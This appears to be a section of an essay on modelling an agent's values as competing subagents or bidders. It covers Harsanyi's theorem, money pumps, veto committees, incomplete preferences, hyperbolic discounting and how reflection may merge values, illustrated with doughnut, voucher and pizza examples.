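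The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to infer them from an agent's preferences. The modeller scores each value's best option 1 and its worst 0. Eating the whole doughnut is best for appetite and worst for health. If the agent is indifferent between eating it and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome for both values and a 40 per cent chance of the worst for both, the weight on appetite is 0.6. A consistent agent therefore has an exchange rate between its values, but the modeller has to measure it.

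Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem to defend utilitarianism (Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). Their objection matters less here than doubts about the theorem's conditions, because a model of bidders makes no claim about what is morally right. An agent that can't choose to eat half might prefer a fair coin toss between appetite and health to letting either one decide outright. No weighted sum allows this preference, because a toss can't score higher than the better of its two results. Hänni also suspects that a human mind may have preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any of its subagents, and a wish to be fair to both could be one of them.

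### Paying to go in circles

Harsanyi's conditions require the agent to have one set of preferences, and context gates can give it a different set in every room. Suppose the agent will eat at home this evening and is carrying a voucher for either a doughnut or a salad. Appetite bids 3 for the doughnut and 0 for the salad, and health bids the reverse. In a bakery, the gate on appetite is 2 and the gate on health is 1. At the doctor's, they swap:

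| Room | Doughnut voucher | Salad voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 6 | 3 |
| Doctor's waiting room | 3 | 6 |

Suppose a coin is worth 1 point in either room. In the bakery, the agent pays a coin to exchange its salad voucher for a doughnut voucher, because the exchange gains it 3 points and the coin is worth only 1. At the doctor's, it pays another coin to change back. It now has its original voucher and two fewer coins, and a trader operating in both rooms could repeat this until the agent ran out of coins.

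Decision theorists call this a money pump. It works only if the ratio of the gates changes. If a room doubled both gates, the agent might pay more for the voucher it preferred, but it wouldn't want to switch back.

### A separate entry for every room

The usual reply is that the table contains four outcomes, not two. Having a doughnut voucher in the bakery and having one at the doctor's are different outcomes, so a single utility function can assign them 6 and 3 without contradiction. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) applies the same reasoning to a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Splitting New York into two states, one for each route, makes the traveller's preferences consistent.

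Sometimes this is clearly right. A person who buys an umbrella when it rains and sunglasses when it clears up has not been exploited. But an umbrella is useful at once, while the voucher is useful only in the evening, when the agent eats in the same kitchen whichever rooms it has visited. We can defend the swaps only if we suppose that the agent cares which voucher it holds in each room. A round trip with both swaps is then worth 5 + 5 = 10 points, and keeping the doughnut voucher throughout is worth 6 + 3 = 9.

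We can test that supposition by offering the agent a free lock that would prevent it from exchanging its voucher. If the supposition were true, the agent would refuse the lock. An agent that paid for such a lock before leaving home would have a preference about dinner that isn't included in the function in the table.

Without a test of this kind, including the situation in the utility function lets every possible agent count as consistent. A function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else makes any behaviour optimal. But that function only lists situations and moves, so it fails Baker's test of compressing the behaviour. The bidding model, with two values and two gates, is a shorter description and also predicts what happens in a room where both gates are open.

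### One currency in the brain

Amitai Shenhav, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks the brain has a single objective. His paper *The affective gradient hypothesis* proposes that affect, or how good or bad things feel, is the only form of value that drives actions. On this view, people act to reach states they expect to feel better and to avoid states they expect to feel worse. Hadi's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026) reports a March 2026 talk in which Shenhav argued that several objectives would need an arbitrator. Unless the brain met some very demanding criteria, that arbitrator would be a homunculus, a little person in the head whose own choices would need explaining.

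Shenhav's view is close to a theory of bidders. When a listener asked about multiple objectives, Shenhav agreed that people can value wine and food along many dimensions, as long as all the dimensions share one value code. On this view, inner conflict is a competition between feelings about different outcomes. The additive model also requires a common scale. The homunculus argument is less convincing against subsumption, where one wire settles a conflict by blocking another, without comparing anything.

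A single currency doesn't guarantee a stable utility function either. In Shenhav's account, people respond to the outcomes they are representing at the time. Someone at a lecture doesn't keep deciding to stay, but if a buzzing phone makes them imagine walking out, they immediately feel how terrible that would be. If the bakery makes the agent imagine the taste of a doughnut and the waiting room makes it imagine a heart attack, the agent could pay for both swaps while acting on its feelings each time.

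Shenhav's lab asked people to list their goals for the day and say how they would feel about achieving each one or failing to. The bad feelings people expected from not pursuing a goal were a better predictor of what they did than the good feelings they expected from pursuing it. This is consistent with a single currency, but also with several values whose bids are added together. A more distinctive prediction of a single currency is that the same representation of an outcome drives both reflexes and deliberate choices, so altering it should change both.

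### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's essay describes a different way to avoid the money pump. For example, a two-member committee might choose a pizza and change its choice only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings, but the committee won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse.

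The committee's preferences are incomplete, which differs from being indifferent. An agent indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom would trade pepperoni for mushroom and a coin, but a committee member who prefers pepperoni might still refuse. No series of trades can leave the committee with something worse than it started with, because every trade leaves each member at least as well off. Wentworth also argues the converse, that if an agent has a finite number of options and its preferences contain no cycles, some such committee represents them. The argument doesn't cover uncertainty, which Wentworth left as an open problem.

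Vetoes would also stop the trade in vouchers. The bakery raises appetite's bids, but health still vetoes the doughnut voucher, so the agent keeps whichever voucher it had. If health's gate shut completely, health would stop vetoing and the trade could resume. The committee also needs no exchange rate, because each member only has to determine whether a change makes things worse.

The drawback is that the agent strongly favors the status quo. An agent with a whole doughnut wouldn't give up even half of it, because appetite would lose 1 point, although health would gain 2.

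### Trading away a veto

By 2023 Wentworth had changed sides. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would gain by contracting with one another until they acted as a single utility maximiser. They illustrate this with their own tastes in pizza:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
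| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose on 10 evenings they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, and on 20 other evenings they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. They could agree in advance that John will give up his veto on all 10 evenings and David will give up his on a random half of the 20. They would eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni would replace mushroom on 10 evenings. Each would gain 10 points in total.

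Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is possible whenever a group prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either A or B. Once no such set of three remains, a utility function can represent the group's preferences.

They also list several problems. The members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which is odd unless a designer or evolution arranges the contract for them. New information can change a pizza's trade value, so the contract may have to specify a whole policy. And if John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no pair of probabilities that appeals to both, though they could then bet with each other.

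### Must a careful agent complete its preferences?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated choices, meaning choices that are worse than an available alternative by the agent's own standards. Suppose an agent prefers a fresh salad to a limp one but has no preference between either salad and a doughnut. It could trade the fresh salad for the doughnut, then the doughnut for the limp salad. Neither trade goes against its preferences, yet it ends up worse off.

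Petersen has the agent choose between whole plans. It rules out any currently acceptable plan that is worse than one it could have followed earlier, so after giving up the fresh salad, it refuses the limp one. Petersen proves that this rule avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty, without completing the agent's preferences. The rule adapts one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

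Gustafsson has objected to policies of this sort. By the second exchange, the fresh salad is gone and the limp salad is no worse than anything still on offer, so the agent has no reason to refuse it. This is a serious objection to the rule as a standard of rationality, but less of a problem for a model of behaviour, because an agent could easily remember what it gave up.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If the bidders can agree on randomised plans in advance, any plan that can't be improved for all of them maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. An observer could therefore describe the chosen plan with one utility function, even if nothing had fixed the weights beforehand. Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but at the start it could have gone either way.

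### Bargaining with tomorrow

A contract between values also has to hold when one of them would gain by breaking it. Suppose the agent is equally likely to receive a whole doughnut or nothing, and can then switch to half. If appetite and health can each veto the switch, each gets 1.5 points on average. If they agree in advance to accept half, each gets 2. But if the whole doughnut arrives, appetite would do better by taking back its veto and blocking the switch, and no outside authority enforces the agreement.

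The psychiatrist George Ainslie has studied this problem as a bargain between a person's present and future selves. In Ainslie's account, people discount a delayed reward roughly in proportion to

value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how impatient they are. Suppose k is 1 per day, a doughnut is worth 5, and the benefit of leaving it is worth 10 but comes two days later. A week ahead, the doughnut counts for 0.6 and the benefit for 1, so the person plans to leave it. With the doughnut on the table, the figures are 5 and 3.3, so the person eats it. The doughnut's nearness acts as a context gate. Discounting by the same proportion each day would never reverse the preference in this way.

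The person can resist by treating today's choice as a precedent. If eating the doughnut today means eating one every day for a week, the seven doughnuts count for 13.0 and the seven benefits of skipping them count for 13.3, so the person skips them. This rule holds without an enforcer because breaking it today gives the person reason to expect to break it tomorrow. But it is fragile, since the person can treat a birthday as an exception that sets no precedent. While the rule lasts, the person acts as if they had one stable utility function, although present and future rewards still compete.

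### What reflection does to the bidders

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo expects values to bargain over how the agent changes and to persist as a result. Even simple values could keep influence they secured before others became much more intelligent, just as childhood goals still affect what adults do. Much as Ainslie does, Ngo suggests that the bargains are binding because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Ngo describes these ideas as speculative. They also require values that understand their situation well enough to negotiate, so they don't apply to something like a reflex for grabbing sweets.

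In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis expects an agent that starts as a bundle of heuristics to become a single optimiser. In this account, a planner infers the agent's goals from its reactions. For example, someone who is alarmed by crunching noises in a forest at night might infer that they want to avoid an ambush, and then that they want to avoid death. Repeating this process combines the goals as far as possible, and any that won't combine become terms in a weighted sum.

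Explicit goals help in unfamiliar places, where the old reactions may not occur. But this doesn't show that the goals have to merge, because a planner could serve appetite in the bakery and health at the doctor's. A better reason to merge them is that an agent would want one exchange rate for both rooms if it noticed it was losing coins on vouchers. The merged goal might leave out some of what went into it. In a forest with no predators, for example, Ruthenis's planner would overrule the alarm.

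Alternatively, one value that can plan might subordinate the others by steering the agent away from experiences that would strengthen them. Ambition, for example, might preserve hunger because a starving agent achieves little, but hunger would count only as far as it served ambition.

A price change could help distinguish these outcomes. Suppose an agent has settled on doughnuts during the week and salad at weekends, and salad then becomes ten times as expensive. If its values have merged, it should give up salad once the cost outweighs the benefit at its single exchange rate. If health has bargained for the weekends, the agent should keep buying salad longer than that rate would justify. If ambition has absorbed the other values, the agent should buy whichever meal helps it work, and the cheaper one if they help equally.
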